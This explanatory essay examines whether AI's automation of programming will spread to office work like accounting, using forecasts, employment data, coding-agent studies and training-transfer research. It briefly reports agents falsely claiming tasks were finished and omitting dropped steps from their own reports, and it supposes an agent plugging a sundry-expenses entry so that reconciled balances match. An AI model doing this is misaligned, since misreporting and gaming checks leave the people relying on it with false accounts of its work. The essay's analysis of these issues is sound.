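# Would the automation of programming spread to other white-collar work, and what new jobs could it create?

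## The question and the terms needed to follow it

AI has changed programming more than any other office occupation. By February 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that AI had written most of the code behind their newest models. Agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, browsers and programs, and checks its own results. Programmers who work with agents describe what they want, and the agents build it.

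Programming is one kind of white-collar work, meaning work that people do mainly with information, usually at a computer. White-collar work is also called "knowledge work" or "office work", and it includes the work of lawyers, accountants, consultants and customer service staff. These workers have reason to ask whether the technology that has automated programming will automate their work too. Some people expect that it will, and soon. Others argue that machines have always taken over old work while people moved on to new work, and that this will happen again.

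### Programmers first, then everyone else

*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) is the most widely read argument that automation will spread beyond programming. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, a start-up that sells AI writing tools, writes, "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." By his account, he describes an app to the AI in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product, which the AI has already opened, clicked through and corrected.

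*Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026), a reply in Fortune, explains that this happened to programmers first because AI companies worked on code first, since models that program well help to build the next models. Shumer roughly estimated the delay in an interview with Intelligencer, which QOSHE reposted as *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). He said engineers see about a year early what everyone else will get. A model might be at level 50 in code and 20 in law, and its successor at 100 in code and 50 in law. The numbers are illustrative, but the claim is that the next model will be as good at law as the current one is at code.

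Shumer argues that programming was automated first because of a business decision, and that nothing about legal or financial work protects the people who do it. Kahn's main objection is that code, unlike most other office work, comes with automatic tests. Shumer expects automation to reach law, finance, medicine, accounting, consulting, writing, design, analysis and customer service in one to five years, though he accepts that licensing, regulation and long-standing trust between people will delay it in some occupations. His evidence from outside software is limited. It consists largely of conversations with lawyers, including the managing partner of a large firm who expects AI to do most of his work before long.

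The essay also makes a claim about what happens to workers afterwards. When factories automated, people retrained for office work, and when the internet hurt retail, they moved into logistics. Shumer thinks workers no longer have that option, because AI is improving at every kind of cognitive work at once and "doesn't leave a convenient gap to move into."

Shumer relies on a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, so the two forecasts are not fully independent. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting. In the Axios article's account, employers would stop opening new positions, then stop refilling the ones that people leave, and finally replace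 staff with AI agents. Shumer repeated the range of one to five years nine months after Amodei gave it, which moves the latest date from May 2030 to early 2031.

Amodei's position has shifted since then, as Lichtenberg (2026) traces in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he spoke of jobs that change and grow, and in June he was again warning of lasting job loss. A month later Peter McCrory, who heads economics at Amodei's company, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment in the United States, where the rate stood at 4.2 per cent in June. The early part of the forecast range therefore passed without the predicted jump, though the forecast still has several years to run. McCrory also reported weaker hiring of young workers in the occupations where AI can do most, and Amodei's forecast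 was about entry-level workers.

### The worker and the work

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made the case for new work a year before Shumer's essay. In *Satya Nadella*, a podcast interview from February 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether an AI would ever automate everything a person can do on a computer. Nadella objected to the question. "Don't conflate knowledge worker with knowledge work," he said, because in his view cognitive labour changes over time.

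Nadella used his own email as an example. Sorting it is knowledge work today, and he would happily leave it to an agent. The agent would then give him three drafts to judge, which is a different, higher-level task. With many agents at work, he expects a new kind of inbox, filled with their questions and the cases they could not settle, that somebody has to manage. When Patel asked whether AI would take over that task too, Nadella said that it might, but that by then "there will be a third thing."

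Patel pressed Nadella with the example of horses, which still outperform cars on some terrain, though that advantage doesn't keep millions of them employed. Nadella answered that people have valued cognitive labour, in today's narrow sense, for only about 200 years, and that other work, such as physical therapy, could gain value as cognitive labour becomes cheap.

Nadella makes what I think is an important concession, that today's knowledge work could probably be automated, so he doesn't dispute Shumer's view that automation can spread. They disagree about the third point, whether people would get the new tasks. Nadella relies on the historical pattern and gives no reason why a person, rather than another agent, would get them. Shumer would reply that the pattern held only because each earlier machine could do a narrow range of things. Both run companies that sell AI, so neither is disinterested.

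### Three things "replace" can mean

People on both sides talk about whether AI will "replace programmers", and they often mean different things by it.

In its weakest sense, the automation of programming means that AI writes the code. This has already happened to many engineers who still have jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in February that developers at leading technology companies have largely stopped writing code line by line, but still build software by directing the AI systems that write it. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that he now spends his time deciding what to build, talking to users and working with colleagues.

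A stronger meaning is that AI does the whole job, including the parts that are not code. A third is that companies hire far fewer programmers. The first can be true without either of these. The second can also be true without the third, because the job may change while AI is learning to do the old version of it.

Amodei drew these distinctions himself when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. In 2025 he had predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of the lines of code within three to six months, and he said that this had come true at Anthropic and at many of its customers. Listeners had taken him to mean that 90 per cent of software engineers would no longer be needed. The two claims, he said, are "worlds apart", and he described a series of steps between them:

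1. AI writes 90 per cent of the code.
2. AI writes all of the code.
3. AI does 90 per cent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing features, setting up computers and writing memos.
4. AI does all of the tasks that engineers have today.
5. Demand for engineers falls by 90 per cent.

Amodei said engineers would still have work at the fourth step, because they could move up to managing and other higher-level tasks. Nadella says something very similar about knowledge workers, but Amodei also expects the fifth step to arrive.

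People confuse the tasks AI can do with the jobs it will eliminate, and they do so in both directions. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that within six to twelve months models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. This is a claim about tasks, but *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) reported it as a warning that the engineers themselves might soon be extinct. Conversely, low unemployment does not prove that AI cannot do the work, because employers may be slow to act on what AI can do, or may want more of what it helps them produce.

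Vredenburgh and Wong (2026), in *Will AI replace coders*, find two such leaps in arguments like Shumer's, from what a model can do to what will happen at work, and from coders' jobs to jobs in general. Coders Vredenburgh interviewed also worried about becoming "babysitters" who only check what AI produces. A count of jobs would miss this change, because coders could keep their jobs and still lose the part of the work they valued.

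### An accounts clerk's week

An example makes the remaining terms easier to understand. Ruth, an invented accounts clerk, works at a wholesaler with nine other accounts clerks. Her job, or occupation, is a set of tasks that her employer pays one person to do. A task is one identifiable piece of that work, such as checking an invoice. The wholesaler then starts using AI, and her week changes as follows.

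| Task | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Entering suppliers' invoices | 14 | 4 |
| Matching invoices to orders and deliveries | 8 | 8 |
| Reconciling the bank statement with the books | 6 | 4 |
| Phoning customers who pay late | 7 | 7 |
| Answering managers' and auditors' questions | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 28 |

An agent now enters the invoices. This is automation, in which AI does a task in place of a person. Ruth still spends four hours checking and correcting its entries, and this time is the review cost. Her work on the bank statement is augmentation, in which AI helps a person who still does the task. The software suggests which payments belong to which entries, and Ruth accepts or rejects each suggestion. This takes her four hours instead of six.

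Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, or that people have observed it doing. Suppose AI could also match invoices to orders, but the wholesaler has not yet connected it to the warehouse records. Then AI could do three of Ruth's five tasks, so her job's exposure is 60 per cent by tasks or 70 per cent by hours. If we count only what AI already does at the wholesaler, it is 40 per cent by tasks or 50 per cent by hours. All four figures are correct, but none of them is enough to tell whether Ruth will keep her job. Complete exposure seems to be rare in practice. McCrory found no occupation in the US Labor Department's list in which people use Claude, Anthropic's AI, for every task.

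The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. After allowing for review, automated invoice entry saves each of the wholesaler's ten clerks ten hours a week, for a total of 100 hours, or two and a half jobs. Augmentation can also allow an employer to cut staff. Help with the bank statements brings the total saving to 120 hours a week, so the wholesaler could do the same work with seven clerks.

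It does not have to. Amodei said at an event in May 2026 that companies can do the same with less or do more with what they have (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). If AI takes over 90 per cent of a job, he suggested, the other 10 per cent can expand to fill a person's whole week. That condition would be hard for Ruth to meet, because her remaining four hours of work would have to grow tenfold and a wholesaler has only as many invoices as its trade produces. A software company, though, might well find a use for ten times as much software.

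New tasks could also make up the difference. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Suppose the wholesaler starts negotiating discounts for early payment, which nobody had time to do before. It also has someone phone every supplier whose bank details change, because forged requests to change them have become more common. If these tasks take 80 hours a week, two of the three lost jobs return, but none do if an agent can do the tasks just as well.

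That last possibility worries Brian Leiter, a law professor at the University of Chicago. In a post reprinted on TaxProf Blog (*Leiter*, 2026), he illustrates the reinstatement effect with the car, which hurt blacksmiths but created jobs in car factories. He doubts that AI will do the same, and quotes Shumer's line about the missing gap. His example also shows that new jobs may not be in the same occupation or place as the old ones, since a blacksmith had to become a factory worker, perhaps in another town, to benefit.

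### Two separate questions

People often argue about two separate questions as if they were one. The first is whether automation spreads from one occupation to others, so that what happened to programmers also happens to Ruth. The second is whether enough new work appears for people.

Automation could spread to other office work and also create new jobs. Nadella expects agents to take over most of today's office tasks while people move on to others. Shumer expects automation to spread but doesn't expect it to create new work. Kahn believes AI will transform office work, but that full automation will come to other fields much more slowly than Shumer thinks, which would leave more time for new work to appear. Automation could also largely stop at programming, and if programmers then found little to replace the work they lost, they would be badly hurt while other workers would be affected little.

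"Enough" also needs care, because the total number of jobs can rise while some workers lose out. If AI makes legal services cheaper and many more people and businesses buy them, the number of lawyers could rise. Lichtenberg points out that this would be good for the partners of large firms and bad for the first-year associates whose work was reviewing documents. Timing matters too, because markets need years to discover new demand and workers need years to retrain, and Amodei himself says that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did.

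## What AI has taken over in software development

Shumer's forecast for the rest of office work depends on his description of programming, in which he tells an AI what he wants and comes back four hours later to a finished app. Some developers work this way, but others watch the agent closely, throw away much of its code and spend hours checking the rest.

### How a coding agent works

The first widely used AI coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot, suggested the next few words or lines while a developer typed. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) describes coding agents, such as Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that take a written description of a whole task and produce a complete pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that a colleague can inspect before they become part of the product.

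An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that surrounds it. The model can only produce text, so when it requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a message with no request.

Suppose that Ruth's wholesaler employs a developer, Tom, and that its accounts system rejects every invoice dated 29 February. Tom could hand the problem to an agent, and the work would go roughly like this:

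1. Tom types an instruction, saying that these invoices fail and asking the agent to find the cause and fix it.
2. The agent searches the project's files for the code that handles dates and reads it, together with a file of standing instructions that Tom keeps for agents.
3. It writes a plan, which is to correct the date check, add a test for leap years and run all the tests.
4. It edits the code.
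5. It runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software gives the right results. One fails, because the monthly report contains its own copy of the faulty check.
6. It reads the error message, corrects the second copy and runs the tests again until they pass.
7. It writes a summary and opens a pull request. Tom reads the changes, then either merges them into the product or sends them back.

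*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analyses 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. The agents used tools 355,942 times, or about 61 times per session and more than eight times for every message they wrote to the user. The agent kept a formal task list in about a fifth of the sessions. It writes its own report at the end, so a developer who reads only that report can miss a step that the agent planned and then dropped.

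Tom can watch the agent and interrupt when it goes wrong, or he can assign the task to an agent on a remote computer and look at the result later. Both ways of working are now common. OpenAI reported more than five million weekly Codex users in June 2026, according to *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), and estimates for Claude Code are similar.

### What developers still do

Writing code was only ever part of a developer's job, and for many it was less than half. Studies cited in AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* found that developers spend anywhere from 9 to 61 per cent of their time coding. In the essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, designing and writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing, checking, integration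 and maintenance. They argue that agents have compressed the second of these and left the other two largely unchanged.

The division is useful, but "largely unchanged" goes too far, because an agent that runs the tests and fixes what fails is already doing part of the delivery. Agents also help people understand software that others wrote. In the SWE-chat collection of sessions, 19 per cent of users' requests were about understanding existing code and 13 per cent were for new code.

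Agents now do most of the searching, drafting, editing, test-running and routine repair. Developers still find out what users need, choose between features, settle the specification, judge whether the tests check the right things, approve the merge and answer for the product when it breaks. Boris Cherny's account of his days at Anthropic fits this description. The developers' tasks are hard to automate partly because somebody has to be accountable for them, as in other occupations.

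According to *SWE-chat* (2026), agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code (code saved as a labelled set of changes) in 41 per cent of sessions. In 34 per cent, the person and the agent both contributed. In the remaining 25 per cent, the person wrote all the code and used the agent for explanation, debugging or housekeeping. The share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the code grew from under 20 per cent to over 50 per cent within eight months.

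AI as Normal Technology reports from the same study that only 44 per cent of the code agents wrote survived into commits, and developers discarded or rewrote the rest. These were open-source developers who volunteered their logs, so they may not be typical.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish "vibe coding", in which the user neither supervises the agent nor reviews its code, from what they call agentic engineering, in which a professional does both. They cite the SWE-chat study, which found that vibe-coded commits introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of commits written by people alone. They doubt that companies can replace engineers with untrained people and an agent, but mainly because production software needs skilled judgment and someone accountable for the result.

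Google DeepMind has an unusually strong reason to remove people from software development but hasn't yet managed to. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the research from end to end. This may already be changing. In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

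### Code written and software delivered

Agents write code quickly, but the amount of finished software has grown far less than the amount of code.

The best evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The economists followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They used internal Microsoft records to help establish when each developer first adopted an AI tool. They then compared each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been similarly active over the preceding twelve weeks. The one-year gap matters because many developers who appeared not to use AI when the adopter started were probably using it privately. As a check, the economists ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI.

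They distinguished three generations of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three, with the measures ordered from code to finished product.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
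| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

In the study, agents that work alongside the developer multiplied lines of code by eight and raised releases by 20 per cent. All the tools together multiplied lines by 17 and raised releases by 30 per cent. People often pair the eightfold rise in code with the 30 per cent rise in releases, as AI as Normal Technology does, which understates the gap between code written and software released. Lines are a poor unit, though, since an agent can use fifty to do what a careful programmer does in ten, so comparing commits with releases is probably fairer.

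Demirer and his co-authors explain the gap by bottlenecks. Each stage of production needs the output of the stage before it and some human effort as well. A pull request, for instance, needs code and also needs a reviewer. They put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other, and at zero it can't do so at all. For a single stage in which code and effort have equal weight (an assumption made here only to keep the sum simple), an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

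output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1, and so does output. If the code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. Even if the code increases without limit, output rises by only 26 per cent. It can rise further only if people put in more effort or AI takes over some of their work, for example by writing code that needs less review. Demirer and colleagues leave open how much of that work AI will take over.

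Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and some may do so just as they begin a large project. Matching reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The data also omit most software that companies build for their own use.

Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that business software has more room to grow, because apps compete for a fixed amount of people's attention while companies have many processes that software could still take over. After agents arrived in February 2025, growth in new packages jumped to 123 per cent on crates.io, the shared code library for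 the Rust programming language, but *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns that such counts don't show how much usable software people gained.

Code review is the most visible bottleneck. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 per cent, while the number of review comments per line fell by about half. The code may have improved, but it is at least as likely that reviewers could not keep up.

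Some of the additional work is fixing bugs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company with a "2x" mandate for its developers. Among pull requests whose titles revealed their type, those with an AI label were 8 percentage points more likely than others to be bug fixes after the mandate. Fixing more bugs may be a real gain if the bugs are old, but it is a smaller one if agents introduced them.

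In an older randomised trial, run in 2025 by the evaluation group METR, AI tools lowered the productivity of 16 experienced developers by 19 per cent on mature projects they knew well. A follow-up in February 2026 left that estimate almost unchanged for the original group, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that METR called its evidence on newly recruited developers very weak. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's tools. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes abilities that are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

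### What has happened to developers' jobs

Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, estimate in *AI and Coder Employment* that the number of coders in the United States grew by about 4.9 per cent a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 1 per cent a year afterwards. They define coders as people in occupations for which programming is an important skill, a group of about 5.7 million at the time of the release.

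Some of that slowdown came from the industries that employ coders, which had hired heavily during the pandemic. To exclude this effect, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same share of coders on its staff as it grew or shrank. Actual coder employment grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly, a difference of roughly 500,000 jobs over three years.

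The figure captures everything that has affected coders in particular since late 2022, though commentators tend to present it as the effect of AI alone. AI is the most likely cause but not the only possible one, since a change in US tax law in 2022 made software development more expensive for companies. The estimate is also sensitive to the definition of a coder. When the economists make that definition about a quarter broader or narrower, most results stay negative but around half lose statistical significance. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs, because many of those people would have found work in other occupations. They found no break in coders' wages.

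The gap widened mainly from the middle of 2024, before agents became common, so agents can't have caused the initial widening. Employers may have held back from hiring because they expected AI to do more of the work, whether or not it was already doing so.

Job advertisements fell earlier and further. Crane and Soto note that openings for software developers on the job site Indeed dropped by more than half over 2022 and 2023, stayed mostly flat from 2024 and had begun to edge up by early 2026. Most of the fall came when AI could do little more than complete lines of code, interest rates were rising and technology companies were correcting their pandemic hiring. The recovery is small, but it came while agents were improving fastest, which doesn't fit well with the expectation that they will soon eliminate the occupation.

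Young workers have done worse. A Stanford study of payroll records found that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the half of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12 per cent relative to the least exposed quarter. Developers are among the most exposed, but the figure also covers other occupations, and because it compares groups, it doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. The finding fits the idea that employers adjust by hiring fewer beginners and seldom dismiss existing staff.

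Some software companies have announced large layoffs and given AI as the reason. AI as Normal Technology examines three announcements from 2026:

- Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI. The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure.
- Snap cut about 1,000 in April after an activist investor demanded savings. Many of the cuts fell on a single division, and AI would be expected to affect coders across the whole company.
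- Intuit cut 3,000 in May, and its chief executive said that AI had nothing to do with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that every such story they checked in software followed the same pattern. They have a thesis to defend, and AI could have contributed to the layoffs alongside financial pressure, but these announcements are weak evidence that agents are already doing the dismissed engineers' work.

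Employment could even rise if cheaper software leads customers to buy much more of it. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that this has happened for decades, as the number of developers kept growing while better tools made each one more productive. Whether AI repeats the pattern depends on the demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If it is high enough, companies need more developers even though each program takes less labour. Crane and Soto say that nobody can know in advance whether it will be, and add that demand has more time to respond in the long run.

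### Programmers and software developers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted programmers separately from software developers for more than two decades. Roughly, a programmer writes code to someone else's specification. A software developer, or software engineer, also helps decide what the software should do, designs it and sees it through to delivery.

AI as Normal Technology points out that the number of programmers has been shrinking since long before coding agents, and that programmers earn much less than software developers. Meanwhile, the number of software developers has multiplied. According to Crane and Soto, programmers made up 0.29 per cent of US employment by 2022 and software developers 1.37 per cent, which works out at about 450,000 and 2.2 million people.

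This history supports Nadella's view in one respect, since the work closest to pure execution declined while a larger occupation grew up around the related tasks. But the figures don't show how many programmers became developers, and some of the shift may only be a change in job title.

Crane and Soto looked at how workers described their own duties and found that software developers do a great deal of coding, although the Labor Department's task list for developers, which emphasises designing software and meeting clients, suggests rather little if taken literally. Agents could therefore take over a large part of many developers' current work, as they could for programmers.

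### How far AI has replaced programmers

If "replace" means only that AI writes the code, the change is well advanced at the leading companies. The share of Google's new code that is generated by AI and then reviewed by engineers rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent in autumn 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. *Vibe Coding* reports that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. Other developers have gone less far. Even in prominent AI projects on GitHub, only 17 per cent of pull requests carried a visible trace of AI by mid-2026, although the true share must be higher because much AI-written code leaves no trace.

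AI has not taken over the whole job. The leading companies have passed the first step Amodei described, at which AI writes 90 per cent of the code, and some are at or near the second, at which it writes all of it. The third requires AI to do 90 per cent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish. Google DeepMind's 88 per cent is a share of code changes, not tasks, so the comparison is inexact, but a lab at the third step would not need people in nearly nine changes out of ten.

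Among coding jobs, employment has fallen sharply only in the narrow occupation of "programmer", and that decline began before AI. The total number of coders was still growing in early 2026, which counts against the view that mass job loss follows once AI can write the code. But growth has slowed, and people in their early twenties are in a weak position. Both fit the first stage of Amodei's forecast, when employers stop opening new positions, but they also fit a pause in hiring by companies that expected too much of AI too soon. Only the next few years of hiring data can distinguish between the two explanations.

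## How skill at programming carries over to other office work

The design of a coding agent is not specific to code. The model can request to open a spreadsheet or search a mailbox as easily as it can request to run a test, and the same model can answer questions about tax or contract law. A company with a programming agent can use it for accounts by connecting it to different files instead of building a new agent. This is probably the best argument for expecting automation to spread, and it depends less on forecasts than Shumer's essay does.

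OpenAI already sells the same models for programming and other office work. *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in 2026, describes the model filling in an American tax return, updating customer records and formatting a legal document. OpenAI made this kind of work faster by changing Codex, its coding agent. In November the company released two successors to the model in Codex and ChatGPT Work at the same time, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

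### A month-end reconciliation

Ruth, the accounts clerk, has to reconcile the bank statement with the books every month, which means explaining each difference between the two. At the end of October the bank shows a balance of £48,210 and the books show £51,430. An agent could do the work like this:

1. Ruth asks the agent to explain the £3,220 difference and to change nothing in the books without her approval.
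2. The agent opens the bank statement and the books, and checks that both cover the whole month.
3. It writes a short program that pairs entries by amount, date and reference, and runs it. Three differences remain.
4. It looks for the cause of each. A customer's payment of £2,800 is in the books but reached the bank in November. The bank took a charge of £150 that nobody entered. An email from another customer confirms a payment of £360, which a clerk typed as £630.
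5. It recalculates both balances, and they match.
6. It drafts the two corrections to the books, with a note explaining them. Ruth reads the draft and approves it.

| | Bank | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at the end of October | £48,210 | £51,430 |
| Payment that arrived in November | +£2,800 | |
| Bank charge nobody entered | | −£150 |
| £360 typed as £630 | | −£270 |
| Corrected balance | £51,010 | £51,010 |

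The matching program is ordinary code, although Ruth never needs to see it. An analyst comparing 500 contracts or a researcher combining several surveys could use an agent in the same way. Much of the work people do on files consists of finding, sorting, comparing and calculating, all of which a short program can do.

The matching balances work much like a software test, since a program can easily check them, but they are a weaker test than they seem. An agent could make a single £420 entry under "sundry expenses" and the balances would match, while the customer's account still showed £270 too much.

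### Learning from automatic scores

AI companies make models good at long tasks partly through reinforcement learning. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, it attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring attempts. This requires a practice environment that a computer can reset and a score that is easy to compute and hard to cheat. Software has both, because a computer can copy a project thousands of times and the tests that programmers already write can score the attempts.

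Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe one such training run in detail. They work at Surge AI, a company that supplies training tasks, and they trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly available model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of these the model had to change an existing program, and its score followed a simple rule:

score = 0 if the change breaks anything that the tests protect; otherwise, new checks passed ÷ all new checks

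A model that passes 3 of 12 new checks scores 0.25. If it passes all 12 but fails one of 100 tests of what worked before, it scores 0. The model made eight attempts at each task, and training favoured those that scored above their average.

Partial credit makes hard tasks useful for training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, each with a one in ten chance of success. All eight will fail 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸), and if only complete success earns marks, training then has no attempt to favour. With partial credit, it can still favour the attempt that came closest. The whole training run took 108 rounds of 128 attempts, nearly 14,000 in total, and programs did all the scoring.

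Most office work has no such scorer. Kahn, who made this objection to Shumer, says AI companies therefore pay millions to firms such as Mercor, which recruit accountants, lawyers and doctors to judge the models' output.

Coding agents can build practice tasks for other occupations. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) had one agent install a program, load it with realistic data and take screenshots to show that it worked. A second agent checked this evidence, because the first often reported that it had finished when it hadn't. A cheaper model then expanded a few sample tasks for each program into many more. This produced over 10,000 tasks in 200 programs, in fields that include medicine, engineering and finance. A small model trained on successful attempts also improved on programs it had not practised on.

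The method works only for software that a researcher can install freely. About 3,400 of the 16,600 programs that Aggarwal and colleagues listed met their conditions, and they replaced others with the nearest available substitute. Scoring is also less certain, because a model does it by comparing screenshots with a checklist. The best model in April 2026 passed 27.5 per cent of the longest tasks, which often took more than 500 steps. But the experiment shows that a model's programming skill can help automation spread even if it doesn't directly improve the model's other skills, because it makes those skills cheaper to teach.

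### What carries over from code

If a model needs separate practice tasks for every field, automation can spread only as fast as companies build them. Automation could spread much faster if practice on code also improves the model at other work. Since early 2025, researchers have tested whether practice on code has this effect, with mixed results.

*SWE-RL* (2025) describes a model that practised only on fixing software faults. Its score on mathematics problems rose from 63.2 to 73.7 per cent, but much of the rise came from writing answers in the required format. When the researchers also accepted another common format, the gain shrank from 10.5 points to 2.8. On a test of general knowledge, the gain was 0.3 points.

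Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on one of six fields at a time and tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved easily after practice in other fields. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables of figures improved little unless the model had practised those tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned plenty of mathematics, code and science from text, so almost any practice could bring it out.

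Tables of figures are the closest of the six fields to Ruth's work, so this result is evidence against skill at code carrying over easily to accounts. A model that practised on a mixture of all six did about as well in each field as a model that had specialised in it, which suggests that companies can add fields without losing much in the others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that practice on code improved the wider reasoning of a model that had already learned to follow instructions, but could impair it in a model that hadn't. All three experiments used models that are weak by today's standards and mostly tested them on short, self-contained questions, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do.

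Mehta and colleagues found that, after 1,700 practice tasks, the agent Kimi improved on all six sets of outside problems they tried. On one set of very large software projects, it completed 5 of 20, up from 1. On another, which mixes software with science, hardware and media tasks, its score rose from 1.4 to 12.1 per cent.

They argue that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and that it learned "a way of finishing work". Before training, it typically built most of what a task required but missed something. In one task with 20 requirements, it put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 checks. After training, it passed them all. In another task, it had to write a program to unpack compressed files, with no standard tool to check it against. The trained model first wrote a program to compress files, then checked that unpacking them restored the originals. An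 accounts clerk also needs to cover every requirement and find an independent check. But none of the six sets consisted of office tasks, so the experiment did not test whether these habits carry over to office work.

Another Surge AI team ran the experiment in the opposite direction. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, none of which involved software engineering. Its success rate on new tasks of the same kind rose from 10 to 27.5 per cent. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real problems from software projects, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. The trained model ran formal tests in 73 per cent of its attempts at these problems, up from 38 per cent, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before training.

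The trained model showed the same habit in office work. When asked to reconcile a library's history books with records spread over several files, the untrained model read part of a spreadsheet, listed 44 books and never checked whether it had read the whole catalogue. The trained model compared two views of the spreadsheet and found the same 347 authors in both before going on. Ruth's agent would make the untrained model's mistake if it missed a page of the bank statement.

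This result comes from one model and one training run, and Ritchie and colleagues did not compare it with an equal amount of practice on code. They also first trained the model on 3,000 successful examples from a stronger model, so some of the improvement may come from copying the stronger model. A companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), reports a rise from 44.9 to 47.7 per cent on a second set of software problems but gives no confidence intervals, and a gain that small could be due to chance.

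AI agents can get better at a task by practicing on a very different one. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), practice on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, carried over well even to realistic simulations of science experiments. Practice on simulated household chores carried over worst of the environments tested. The paper links the difference to how much information the agent has to take in and how long a plan it needs. Large software projects involve a lot of information and long plans, so code could be good training for other work.

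Together, these experiments make it likely that working habits such as keeping track of requirements and checking results carry over from code. They give much less reason to think that a model learns from code what a good contract or a sound audit looks like. None of them trained an agent on code and then tested it on office work, which is the transfer that matters most for Shumer's forecast.

The model that scores highest on programming doesn't always lead in other fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on a general index kept by the research group Epoch AI, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The gaps are small, and AI companies train their models on many fields at once, so rankings like this can't isolate the effect of training on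 code.

### Among the first and also the last

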